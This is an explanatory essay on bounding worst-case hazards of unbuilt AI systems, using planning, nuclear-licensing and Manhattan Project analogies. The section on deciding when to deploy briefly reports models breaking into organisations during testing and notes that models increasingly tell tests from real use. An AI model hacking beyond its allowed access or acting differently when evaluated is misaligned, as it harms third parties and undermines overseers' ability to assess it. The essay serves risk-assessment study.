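# Worst-case and bounded-scenario assessment of hazards from AI systems not yet built

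## What it means to assess an AI system before it exists

In bounding analysis, an assessor works out the most harm a project could cause, whatever its details turn out to be, and compares that with the harm people will accept. This doesn't require predicting the actual harm, so the method suits decisions that must be made before the design is settled. For instance, a planning authority may have to rule on a wind farm before the owner has picked the turbines. AI developers now face such decisions about systems whose abilities nobody can describe in advance, and people disagree about whether the method can work for these systems too.

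Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made one such decision in the autumn of 2026, when it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy and run) and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend, according to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. No incident had prompted the delay. Training would start in January, or later if the safety work had not gone far enough, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. OpenAI, a rival developer, also put its largest planned training run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

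When the staff must choose whether to start a training run, they know how much data and computing power it will use, but not what the model will be able to do, what it will tend to pursue, who will use it, or what anyone will later add to it.

Abilities are the best studied of these unknowns. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that particular abilities can appear unpredictably even while overall performance improves steadily. In their example, models became sharply better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step, though one might have expected the skill to grow gradually with model size. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are, and they do not yet know whether new forecasting methods will help.

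A larger example came after that survey, whose evidence stops before December 2025, when most experts agreed that AI could not solve mathematical problems that call for novel insight. Later in 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's scores on log-perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of a fixed body of code (lower is better). GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Models below 0.80 improved abruptly in cybersecurity and mathematics, and at about 0.76 they began consistently to resolve long-standing open problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would arrive at which score (quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). A developer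 can plan a training run to reach a target score without knowing what the model will be able to do at that score.

A model's goals are no easier to foresee. Bengio and colleagues explain that developers train models on things they can measure, such as predicting the next word, which only partly match what the developers want. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its own assessment that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

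Ordinary risk assessment begins by defining a product's intended use, its operating conditions and the people likely to handle it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most AI risk standards date from the time of narrow systems, for which such a description is feasible. A general-purpose model has no comparable list of uses, conditions and users, and its abilities can grow after training as developers refine it, connect it to tools and let it compute for longer before it answers. thezvi notes that the perplexity score of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because nearly all the progress in between came from work done after the initial training.

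### Prediction, probability and bound

An assessor facing these gaps can offer a prediction, a probability or a bound, and readers of safety documents often confuse them.

A prediction is a claim about what will happen. Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents could complete software tasks that take a human expert thirty minutes, with about 80% success, and that the length of such tasks had been doubling roughly every seven months. If the trend held, agents would manage tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. These projections depend on the doubling time. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reported. If this means the doubling time has halved, agents would progress from thirty-minute tasks to tasks of about 58 hours in two years,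 compared with about five hours at the old rate.

A probability estimate expresses how likely an outcome is, as a number or a grade. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers asked how likely it was that AI would soon compress six years of progress, on the scale of 2018 to 2024, into two. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters, who are skilled generalists, gave 8%. AI developers already use such estimates. Anthropic grades the claims in its *Risk Report* as "unlikely" or "very unlikely", and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to estimating the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A rating of "unlikely" does not rule out the event or limit how bad it would be.

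A bound is a level that the harm will not exceed. An assessor can set one without predicting what will happen or how likely it is, so a bound can be very inaccurate and still be useful. If the true harm is 2 on some scale, the bound is 50 and people will tolerate 100, the bound is 25 times too high but leads to the same decision as the true figure. If the bound is 90 and the true harm is 110, the error is much smaller, but it leads people to approve a project they would have refused. Bounds that are too high can also cause losses, since a bound of 150 on a harmless project would stop it and forfeit its benefits. But a developer can return to a refused project with better evidence, whereas it may not be possible to recover from a catastrophe.

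### The method in symbols

Let *T* be the set of systems that a decision would permit. For AI, each member *t* has to be a complete possibility: a model with certain abilities and tendencies, together with the safeguards around it, the people who use it and the changes they make to it. Let *H(t)* be the harm from system *t* in the worst circumstances it might meet. The bound *B* is the largest value of *H* over *T*:

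*B* = max *H(t)*, for all *t* in *T*

No assessor has *H* itself. In practice the assessor has an estimate, *E(t)*, and takes *B* to be the largest value of *E*. Write *t\** for the system that the developer eventually builds and *L* for the most harm that people will tolerate. The argument then needs three things to hold:

1. *t\** is in *T*. The developer builds something that the assessor covered.
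2. *E(t)* ≥ *H(t)* for every *t* in *T*. The assessor has not underestimated the harm anywhere in the set.
3. *B* ≤ *L*. The worst estimate is still tolerable.

Together they give a chain:

*H(t\*)* ≤ *E(t\*)* ≤ *B* ≤ *L*

The method is attractive for systems that do not yet exist because the assessor does not need to know which member of *T* the developer will build, or how probable each one is. The safety margin is the distance from *B* up to *L*.

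Strictly, the second requirement is stronger than the conclusion needs, because *B* only has to be at least as large as every *H(t)*. Underrating a mild case would not invalidate the conclusion. But nobody knows beforehand which cases are mild, and the underrated one may be the worst. A wide *T* makes it easy to be sure that the finished system falls inside it, but it also includes worse possibilities, which push *B* up towards *L*.

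As a simple case, suppose that a site owner acquires a sealed, unlabelled storage tank. Nobody knows what liquid is in it or how much, but its internal volume is 20 cubic metres. The owner plans to stand it in a walled basin that can hold 25 cubic metres. Here *T* contains every possible filling of this tank, from empty to full, and the harm is the volume that could leak. The bound is 20, the tolerable level is 25, and the margin is 5. The tank may hold only 3 cubic metres, in which case the bound is nearly seven times too high and the basin is larger than it needs to be. Suppose instead that the owner finds an old delivery note for 12 cubic metres, takes that as the worst case and builds a basin for 15. If the tank is full and all of it leaks, 5 cubic metres will overflow the basin.

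Each requirement can fail while the comparison "20 is less than 25" remains correct. If a plumber connects a second tank of 10 cubic metres, 30 cubic metres can drain out, and the system is no longer the one the owner assessed. If the liquid is propane under pressure, it will boil off into roughly 270 times its volume of flammable gas, so measuring the liquid's volume misses the harm that matters. If 6 cubic metres of rainwater have collected in the basin, it has room for only 19 of the tank's 20.

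A bound above the tolerable level is not evidence that harm will follow. If a 20-cubic-metre tank stands in a 16-cubic-metre basin, the owner cannot use the tank's volume alone to show that the basin would hold a leak, though the tank might be nearly empty. The owner could still cut an overflow outlet three-quarters of the way up, so that the tank can never hold more than 15 cubic metres. Engineers and planners do the same when they set a parameter envelope, a set of upper and lower limits that any final design must fall within.

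AI developers can do something similar. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk depends on what builders and governments choose to do, and is not fixed like the odds in a throw of dice. In the notation above, they can shrink *T* and lower *H*. But they have no obvious counterpart to the tank's steel wall, a physical quantity that anyone can measure and that plainly caps the harm.

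### When developers have to decide

The choice comes up at least three times for an AI model: before training, before the company's own staff use the model, and before release.

Before training, the evidence about an AI system consists of the planned amounts of data and computing power, the trends across earlier models, and those models' test results. A developer can also examine new methods separately. According to *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* (Mathur), Anthropic assesses significant algorithmic advances for safety, and for how easily people can monitor the result, before using them in training. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews ten techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories that could help AI developers and do not depend on a finished product. The techniques include scenario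 analysis, in which assessors construct possible futures and search them for hazards, and the Delphi technique, a procedure for collecting and combining expert forecasts. The paper also cites a survey of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, 94% of whom thought that companies should assess risks before training as well as before deployment. Amodei now wants a law to require assessment before training and to let regulators block the training.

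Once a model is trained, the company can test it and must decide whether its own staff may use it. This decision is separate from public release because a model can do damage without being available to the public. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several cases from 2026. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test of its cybersecurity skills. A Meta model got into another company after a mistake in the set-up of a test gave it access to the internet. All of these happened during testing, so an assessor has to treat testing itself as a hazard. Outsiders see little of this stage, although companies often run models internally that are more capable than those they sell. Anthropic reviews models before deploying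 them internally. It has also adopted a trial rule for one especially sensitive use. Lotz reports that after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research to improve the abilities of later models.

Developers have the most evidence about a model at release, when they can draw on their own evaluations, outside research, expert advice, and experience with models already in use, all sources that OpenAI names in its framework. This evidence still has serious gaps. Test results depend so much on the exact prompts and examples that it is hard to prove a model cannot do something, and models have increasingly learned to tell a test from real use, as Bengio and colleagues report. In 2025, several developers could not rule out from their tests that their models would give meaningful help to novices who wanted to make biological weapons, so they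 released the models with extra safeguards. Acting on a risk they could not exclude is a form of worst-case reasoning, but they based it on inconclusive tests rather than a calculated limit.

Evidence about a model's hazards improves between the decision to train it and the decision to publish it, but the company's options narrow. A company that declines to train a model has no weights for anyone to steal. After training, it must guard the weights, and if it publishes them, it cannot take them back. A bound on the hazard would be most useful before training, when the model cannot be tested, but assessors then have the least evidence for setting one.

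### Five positions

People take five positions on how to handle hazards of this kind, in AI and in older fields. Some would have the developer fix limits on the design in advance, so that the project can be assessed as if it had reached them. Others, most of them physicists answering fears that an experiment might destroy the Earth, try to prove the catastrophe impossible even on assumptions that exaggerate the danger. Critics of worst-case reasoning prefer to decide on credible evidence and probabilities, because someone can always imagine a worse case. Defenders of a strict precautionary principle, the idea that protection need not wait for proof of harm, hold that nobody should build a system unless a limit on its harm can be shown. The leading AI companies mostly build in steps, testing each system before release and adding safeguards when it reaches a capability threshold, a level of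 ability they specified beforehand.

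## The case for fixing limits on the design and assessing at the limits

For decades, planners and nuclear regulators have approved projects before their designs were finished. The owner commits to a set of design limits, called a parameter envelope. An assessor works out the harm from the worst design those limits allow, and the permit forbids anything outside them. The owner can then keep choosing suppliers and drawing plans, while the public already knows how bad the result could be.

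Some projects will never have a finished design to assess unless somebody approves them first. Investors and tenants hesitate to commit money to a site that may never get permission, and without them the developer doesn't know what to build. An envelope of design limits allows the project to be assessed and approved before the design is finished. A permit that contains those limits also makes it unlawful to build something that the assessor never considered.

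### The Rochdale business park

In February 1998 two developers applied for outline permission to build Kingsway Business Park in Rochdale, a town in north-west England. Outline permission settles whether a site may be built on and leaves matters such as layout, appearance and landscaping for later approval. The council decided that the project needed an environmental assessment, but there was no design yet, so the developers' consultants studied an illustrative masterplan and a rough schedule of land uses. The council granted permission that August.

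Opponents won a court challenge in May 1999, in a case known as Tew. In *Regina v Rochdale Metropolitan Borough Council ex parte Milne*, the judge, Sullivan (2000), described what had gone wrong. The council had never approved the masterplan. It told the developers to produce a new layout and substantially changed the area set aside for warehouses, which would have altered the space left for everything else. The council had therefore permitted a different business park from the one the consultants assessed, and Sullivan could cancel the permission without deciding whether the permitted park would do more damage. In the notation used earlier, the consultants' set *T* held a single design, which the developers were not obliged to build.

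Sullivan had suggested a remedy in the Tew judgment. The assessors could study a range of floor areas, and the council could attach conditions that kept the development within that range. The developers applied again in July 1999. They submitted a masterplan that formed part of the application, a 63-page account of the design principles and a schedule covering all 20 plots. For the largest building, a warehouse, the schedule gave 80,412 square metres of floor, a height of 25 metres and 804 parking spaces. The developers fixed the position and access of the buildings on seven plots and left these undecided on the other thirteen. They also left the detailed design of every building for later.

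This time the council tied the permission to the documents. The developers had to substantially follow the layout, keep each building below its listed height and carry out the protective measures in the environmental statement. The council explained that any material change to the layout might have effects that nobody had assessed.

One of the original opponents, Milne, sued again. Milne's barrister argued that the law required a full description of the project, and that a worst-case assessment could not make up for missing details. The barrister also argued that the regulations asked for the *likely* significant effects, and that an assessment was meant to get the best result for the environment, which a developer does not achieve by showing that the worst case is tolerable.

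Sullivan rejected the challenge in July 2000. The developers did not expect to fill the park until 2013, and no one could know what a building would look like until it had a tenant. Complete drawings would have been "an immensely detailed work of fiction". Where the effects are uncertain, a cautious worst-case approach is a proper way to assess the likely effects, and it ensures that the protective measures are strong enough for the worst case.

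Sullivan set three requirements for this flexibility. The application must acknowledge that the details will change and confine the changes within clearly defined parameters. The assessment must cover the likely significant effects of a project that can vary within those parameters. The authority must then impose conditions that hold the project to the assessed parameters. He also warned developers against asking for more flexibility than they need, since an authority that finds it unnecessary can demand more detail or refuse consent.

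The worst case Sullivan accepted was milder than the worst the permission physically allowed. The council could have approved a rainbow-coloured warehouse, but Sullivan saw no need to assess one because approval was unlikely. The consultants had defined the worst case as the lowest standard a reasonable authority might accept. For noise and dust during construction, they used the minimum that the pollution regulators would require. Sullivan held that assessors may assume such authorities will do their work with reasonable competence. The bound therefore depends on the competence of other institutions, which is a modest assumption for a warehouse in a country with long-established pollution laws. An AI developer who borrows the method would have to say which outside controls can be relied on in the same way.

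### The procedure that planners use now

British planners call the method the Rochdale envelope. The Planning Inspectorate's *Advice Note Nine* (2018) explains how to apply it to large infrastructure projects in England and Wales, such as power stations and rail freight terminals.

An applicant first has to justify the flexibility by identifying which details are undecided, explaining why, and saying when it expects to settle them. It should settle everything it can before applying. Local people also need to understand the range of possible projects, because they have a legal right to a say before the application is submitted.

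Next the applicant sets the parameters, for example a maximum height for the chimney of a gas-fired power station, or a maximum and minimum number of turbines for a wind farm. The assessors then look for the values within those limits that would do the most harm, and assess those. They must also consider how harms combine. Noise and air pollution might each be too slight to matter alone but still harm the same animals together, and a neighbouring project might add to both.

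Finally, the limits go into the development consent order, the legal document that authorises construction. The applicant has to use the same limits there as in the assessment, or it will repeat the mistake that led the court to quash the first Rochdale permission.

### Why every limit cannot go to its maximum

The third step takes some care, as offshore wind shows. Until a developer picks a turbine, it may be unable to choose the foundations, and the cable route may also be undecided. The developer of Awel y Môr, a wind farm off the Welsh coast, drew up a design envelope covering cables, lighting, and even oils and fluids.

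Suppose a developer wants to build 600 megawatts of capacity and is choosing between two turbines. These figures are invented, but the pattern is realistic.

| | Many small turbines | Few tall turbines | Every limit at its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turbines | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Capacity of each | 10 MW | 20 MW | 20 MW |
| Height to blade tip | 200 m | 300 m | 300 m |
| Piling time per foundation | 4 hours | 5 hours | 5 hours |
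| Total piling time | 240 hours | 150 hours | 300 hours |
| Total capacity | 600 MW | 600 MW | 1,200 MW |

Piling means hammering the foundations into the seabed, and the noise can injure or drive away marine mammals. The small turbines need more hours of piling, so they are the worst case for prolonged noise, while the tall ones may be the worst case for the view from the beach. The last column describes a farm with twice the intended capacity, which nobody has proposed. Assessors should therefore find a separate worst case for each kind of harm and base each one on a farm the developer could build. The Rochdale consultants likewise explained that their worst case differed from one effect to another.

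Even noise can have two worst cases. The total hours of hammering matter if the animals abandon the area, but the loudest single blow matters if it could deafen a porpoise close by. Larger foundations may need a more powerful hammer, and developers do try to change hammer energy. In its *Environmental Appraisal of Increased Hammer Energy* (2018), Innogy Renewables UK modelled the underwater noise from a stronger hammer at its Sofia wind farm and compared the effects on fish and marine mammals with those of the design envelope already consented.

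Adding up the separate worst cases produces a figure that is too high. In general, for two harms *H₁* and *H₂*:

max (*H₁* + *H₂*) ≤ max *H₁* + max *H₂*

Suppose people score the harm from a wind farm's noise and its effect on views on a single scale. Small turbines score 8 for noise and 3 for views, a total of 11, while tall ones score 5 and 7, a total of 12. The worst possible farm therefore scores 12, but adding the worst noise score to the worst view score gives 15. That is still a valid bound, but if people will tolerate 13, it would lead them to refuse a project that is acceptable with either turbine. Shearer (2013) observed this problem in planners' assessments of several wind farms together. As turbines grow, developers need fewer of them to reach the same capacity, so the combined worst case overstates the damage and puts acceptable projects at risk of refusal.

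Assessing only at the limits is enough when harm rises or falls steadily between them, as the view from the beach worsens with each extra metre of turbine height. It fails when harm peaks somewhere in the middle. If a cable may come ashore anywhere along ten kilometres of coast and there is a reef halfway, an assessor who studies only the two ends will miss the worst landing point. The assessor has to find the worst design inside the envelope, which is only sometimes at the edge.

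### Reactors that nobody has chosen

American nuclear licensing takes the idea further, because an envelope there can cover competing technologies. Since 1989, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) has allowed a company to seek an early site permit, which approves a site before the company picks a reactor. The permit lasts ten to twenty years and is renewable, so new reactor designs may appear while it is in force.

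The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Industry Guideline for Developing a Plant Parameter Envelope* (2010) describes how to build the envelope. The company sends the same worksheet to every reactor vendor it is considering, compares their answers and selects a bounding value for each parameter. For the reactor's heat output, this is the highest figure any vendor gives. For snow it is the lowest, because each figure is the weight of snow that a vendor's buildings can bear, and the snow load at the site must not exceed what the weakest roof can hold.

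For each radioactive substance that a plant releases in normal running, the company takes the highest figure among the designs. If reactor A would release 10 units of one substance and 2 of another, and reactor B would release 4 and 6, the envelope contains 10 and 6. The result is a "surrogate plant", a composite that stands in for all the candidates. McDowell and Goodman (2021) report in *Advanced Nuclear Reactor Plant Parameter Envelope and Guidance* that the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, combined four small reactor designs in this way for a site at Clinch River. They caution that a reactor matching an envelope's values may not be possible to build. The surrogate plant doesn't need to be buildable, provided that every real candidate does less harm.

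The Commission approves the envelope, not the designs behind it. A reactor that no vendor had thought of can therefore use the site later if it fits within the envelope. If it exceeds one of the values, the applicant has to work out the effect and show that it is acceptable. This conformity check happens years after the assessment, and how far the site permit can be relied on depends on how well the check is done.

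The Nuclear Energy Institute admitted in 2010 that the method breaks down for accidents. Radioactive material would escape by different routes and at different rates in different designs, and different processes would remove some of it along the way. No single set of numbers can bound all these releases, so the guideline allows a company to postpone the detailed analysis until it has chosen a reactor. In a later revision, the Institute recommended studying severe accidents, in which several systems fail at once, through a few representative designs. These do not provide a bound, because a design that the company leaves out might do worse. The Institute defended the approach by arguing from probability that new reactors pose far less risk than existing ones, whose risk is already low.

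### The American rule of 2026

In April 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a rule that applies envelopes to new reactors without being tied to a particular site or design. It took effect on 26 May. The Commission had planned to cover only "advanced" reactors, but later opened the rule to any new reactor that fits the limits, whatever its technology.

The Commission's specialists listed 119 environmental issues that might arise from building, running and dismantling a reactor. For each one, they asked whether they could find limits within which the effect would be "small", meaning undetectable or too minor to noticeably alter any important feature of the resource. Some limits apply to the plant, such as its height, water use, emissions, noise and number of employees, and others to the site, such as its size, the bodies of water that supply it and the population nearby.

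| Number of issues | How the Commission treats them |
|---|---|
| 100 | Settled in advance as small or beneficial, if the plant and site stay within the limits |
| 17 | Left for review of the individual project |
| 2 | Left open because the science is uncertain |

This reverses the order used in an early site permit, where a company gathers the designs it might buy and calculates how much harm a composite of them would do. The Commission started from the level of harm it would accept and looked for the largest plant that would stay below it. In the earlier notation, it fixed *L* first and then chose *T* to fit.

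An applicant can check its plant against the limits one issue at a time. If it meets them for 97 of the 100 issues, it can adopt the Commission's findings on those 97, but it must write its own analysis of the other three and of the 17 issues that always need one. It must also write a new analysis of any issue on which significant new information comes to light, even if its plant is within every limit. Applicants may instead assess everything themselves. The Commission estimates that full use of the scheme would save up to $37.7 million, assuming 45 applications over ten years.

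Some of the 17 issues are there because the law requires separate consultation, for instance over endangered species or historic sites. Others are there because the method did not work for them. The specialists found no practical way to set comprehensive limits on the heat and chemicals a plant might discharge into rivers and lakes. They also could not judge how cooling water would affect aquatic life without knowing how the discharge would spread and what lived there. Some technologies also fall outside the limits. The generic finding on fuel manufacture does not cover metal fuel or the liquid fuel of molten salt reactors, so applicants who want to use them have to analyse that issue themselves.

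The two open issues concern the effect of electromagnetic fields on human health, during construction and during operation. Studies have found no consistent evidence of harm, and the Commission considers the science too uncertain for a general conclusion. It will not ask applicants to analyse the question unless the evidence improves. This scheme sets no limit on an uncertain hazard and requires no assessment of it. That may be sensible for electromagnetic fields, which researchers have studied for a long time, but it would be a poor rule for a technology whose main dangers are uncertain.

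Severe accidents were harder to settle, and the Commission's 2024 proposal left them for project review. Commenters argued that its existing studies of severe accidents, made for old reactors seeking longer licences, already bounded the risk from new ones. The Commission partly agreed. It refused to apply those studies to every new design without adaptation, but it developed limits for severe accidents and moved them to the settled list. For most of the hundred issues, the envelope limits the harm itself. For severe accidents, the Commission takes probability into account when it grades the consequences, so a very rare disaster can count as "small" even if it would be terrible.

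A mistake in a generic finding would carry over into every application that relied on it. Opponents of a particular reactor cannot dispute such a finding in its licensing case unless the Commission grants a waiver, though they can petition to change the rule. When one commenter objected that this was too restrictive, the Commission replied that applicants and its own staff must look for new information, and that it intends to review the findings every ten years. The list of issues can also change for reasons unrelated to evidence. Three of the 122 issues in the proposal disappeared from the list. Two of them concerned environmental justice, meaning how harms fall on disadvantaged communities, and the Commission removed those two after a change in government policy.

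### Limits that are too wide, and bounds that hide differences

Critics of envelopes and planners both worry that a developer could set limits so loose that the assessment describes nothing in particular. The Planning Inspectorate tells applicants that the limits must not be so wide that they amount to a different project from the one the public was consulted on, and that leaving many details undecided may make a sound assessment impossible. Lucy Whitter, an environmental scientist at the consultancy Peter Brett Associates, holds that assessors must consider every arrangement the limits allow. If a permit for shops, homes and offices caps only the total floor space, the traffic specialist has to assume the mix that generates the most traffic, and the waste specialist may have to assume a different one.

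Assessing a design at its limits gives the developer a reason to keep those limits tight. Whitter advises assessors to tell the designers early about any arrangement that would do serious damage, so that the designers can narrow the limits to exclude it. The incentive works only if the worst case is assessed honestly and somebody can refuse permission. A developer that sets its own limits, does its own assessment and grants its own permission loses nothing by making the limits vague.

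A more stubborn problem is that bounds can make different options look alike. If one reactor would cause 2 units of harm and another 20, and one envelope with a bound of 50 covers both, an official who sees only the bound has no reason to prefer the safer reactor. Milne's barrister had a point, because showing that the worst case is tolerable does not help anyone choose the best option. Sullivan's reply that protective measures should suit the worst case answers only part of the complaint.

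McDowell and Goodman faced this problem when they prepared envelopes for the US Department of Energy, which was planning to host experimental reactors in Idaho. The candidates ranged from under 1 megawatt of electricity to over 500, and their coolants included gas, liquid metal and molten salt. They split the range into two envelopes by heat output and recommended that the Department assess them as separate projects, to give the public a better idea of the possible effects. The plant in the smaller class takes up 8 acres and consumes 450 gallons of water a minute, while the plant in the larger class takes up 50 acres and consumes 5,850 gallons. A single envelope would have put the small reactors' water use at 5,850 gallons a minute, thirteen times the limit for their own class.

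Splitting the envelope helps when designs differ in size, but some of these reactors were of fundamentally different types. Waste from a molten salt reactor contains substances that other reactors don't produce, and McDowell and Goodman concluded that an assessor could learn nothing useful about a gas-cooled design from its releases. Fuel type and coolant type have no highest value, so they listed the possibilities, chose what they considered a reasonable value where they could, and warned that each real reactor might need further analysis. Where vendors had no figures yet, McDowell and Goodman sometimes used the legal limit on emissions as the bound, which holds only if the operator obeys the law.

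## The case for proving a catastrophe impossible under exaggerated assumptions

A parameter envelope works only as long as someone makes the builder stay within it. Physicists who feared that a new machine might destroy the Earth looked for limits that no builder could break. They set every uncertain quantity to the most dangerous value that the laws of physics allow and calculated whether the disaster would follow. If it would not, they could rule it out without learning the true values. In the notation used earlier, they deliberately made the estimate *E* too high, so that it could not fall below the real harm *H*.

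### The fear that a bomb would ignite the air

In 1942 a small group of theorists met in Berkeley, California, to plan the atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what the explosion would do to the air around it. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. If that energy made nearby nitrogen fuse too, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

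Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the case against this in a classified Los Alamos report in August 1946. The reaction can spread only if hot air gains energy from fusion faster than it radiates energy away, as Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain. The three physicists called the ratio of these rates the safety factor:

*S(T)* = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy gain, at temperature *T*

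If *S* is above 1 at every temperature, the reaction dies out no matter how hot the bomb makes the air. The formula does not include the bomb's design, so the result would also cover hydrogen bombs, which nobody had yet built.

To set an upper limit on the gain, the physicists needed to know how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, which nobody had measured. Physicists express this as a cross section, the target area that one nucleus presents to another. The report used the full geometrical size of the nuclei, about 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres), which assumes that every direct hit causes fusion. In reality, nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so slow ones rarely touch. The physicists allowed for this repulsion in one version of the calculation, but in a more pessimistic version they ignored it and used 2 barns at every speed.

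The physicists also assumed that every fusion of two nitrogen nuclei releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), although many would release less. This is the energy released by the most energetic common outcome, which produces a magnesium nucleus and a fast helium nucleus, called an alpha particle. They disregarded the case where the two nuclei simply merge, because it is rare and its energy escapes as gamma rays. Steam thrown up from the sea would add hydrogen to the air, so they also checked the reactions of hydrogen with nitrogen and found that these could not add significantly to the energy gain they had already assumed.

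Most of the loss comes from electrons, which emit X-rays when they swerve past nuclei. The physicists chose assumptions that kept this loss low. They assumed that fusion heats only the nuclei at first, and that the electrons pick up heat by colliding with them. The electrons therefore stay cooler than the nuclei and radiate less. A large enough fireball might trap its own X-rays, and Wiescher and Langanke note that the fireball of the first nuclear test was opaque at its hottest. According to the report, though, trapped radiation would absorb so much energy that fusion could never bring the fireball to the necessary temperature.

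With all these choices, the loss still exceeded the gain at every temperature, but the margin shrank as the air got hotter. At 3 MeV, about 35 billion degrees, the reaction fell short by a factor of 60, according to the official history of the Los Alamos laboratory, *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961). The safety factor in the report reached its lowest value, about 1.6, at a little over 10 MeV. That is a thin margin when the whole atmosphere is at risk, but it was calculated with the exaggerated assumptions. If the true cross section were 1 barn, the gain would halve and the factor would be 3.2.

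The physicists then asked whether a bomb could heat enough air to such a temperature. The fastest alpha particles travel about 57 metres through air, so they would escape from a smaller hot region and carry its energy away. A sphere of air with that radius contains roughly 4 × 10³¹ nuclei. At a temperature of 10 MeV, each nucleus carries 15 MeV on average, which makes 6 × 10³² MeV, not counting the electrons. A kilogram of uranium or plutonium releases about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV if all of it splits. The bomb would therefore have to split more than a million kilograms, even if all of the energy went into the air. The physicists thought at most 1% would be available for heating, which raises the requirement to over 100 million kilograms, compared with the roughly one kilogram split by the first test bomb.

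They also considered a milder reaction, in which the nitrogen turns into carbon and oxygen. It would need a hot region only 7 metres in radius, but it releases less energy, so its safety factor is higher.

In the report's abstract, Teller and the others concluded that a chain reaction would be impossible even for bombs of more than 1,000 cubic metres, because electrons in a large volume of hot air also lose energy by colliding with escaping X-rays. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the abstract at length. Wiescher and Langanke, however, read the report as leaving the danger open for much larger bombs.

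They were more cautious at the end of the report, where they could not rule out some less simple way for the air to burn. They also warned that a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might still do worldwide damage through ground shock and radioactive contamination. Their calculation covered only a fire that spreads without limit. Because the argument was complex and had little experimental support, they called further work "highly desirable".

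In the early 1950s, the Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator to measure these cross sections. Alexander Zucker, one of the physicists on the team, recalled that nobody told them directly what the measurements were for. The team found nitrogen less likely to fuse than the 1946 report had assumed, so the report had indeed exaggerated the likelihood.

### What the physicists knew before the test

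The report came out thirteen months after the first nuclear test, Trinity, in July 1945. If its calculation was the first, the scientists had run that test without ruling out a global catastrophe.

Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, denied this. In a 1991 interview, published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he said he had worked on the problem in 1942, found the reaction "incredibly unlikely" and soon persuaded Teller and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director. Hawkins and colleagues also place the calculation early in the project, and one historian has found a reference to a 1943 paper on the subject by Konopinski and Teller. Wiescher and Langanke write that Bethe's early estimates made ignition very improbable, but that nobody could call it impossible without measured cross sections. The evidence suggests that the scientists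 had some sort of bound before Trinity and wrote up the fuller version afterwards.

The most famous number in the story probably did not come from the calculation. Oppenheimer took the worry to Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge of bomb research at Chicago. Wiescher and Langanke date the visit to the summer of 1942, while Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates it to July 1943. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in a Sunday newspaper supplement. She wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is about nine times smaller.

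Bethe said that Buck had misunderstood Compton and that Compton had never seen the calculations. Nautilus gives another reason for doubt: many of Compton's quotations in Buck's article repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word. Bethe also denied that any probability applied: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

Teller remembered it differently. In an interview for Web of Stories, an archive of filmed recollections, he said that an early assurance put the chance of catastrophe at one in a million, and that the Oak Ridge measurements and later calculations by the physicist Lowell Wood lowered it to one in many trillions. Bethe was addressing whether nitrogen can burn in this way, which no bomb test will change, while Teller was allowing for some chance that the calculation was wrong.

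### Collisions that already happen in nature

Bethe (1946) also made an argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that relied less on calculation. A bomb heats the surrounding air to about a million degrees, while the centre of an ordinary star is at about 20 million. The elements in air and water are common in stars too. If they reacted quickly at such temperatures, the stars would have used them up or would shine much more brightly. Bethe used this only as supporting evidence, because astronomers' knowledge of the temperatures inside stars itself depends on theory.

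Half a century later, the case for safety relied much more on evidence of this kind. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. According to *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009), the alarm began after members of the public asked whether the collider might make a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but mentioned another possibility, the strangelet. This is a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the two kinds of quark found in ordinary nuclei. Some versions would be harmless, but a stable one with a negative charge would attract ordinary nuclei, absorb them and grow, perhaps until it had converted the whole planet.

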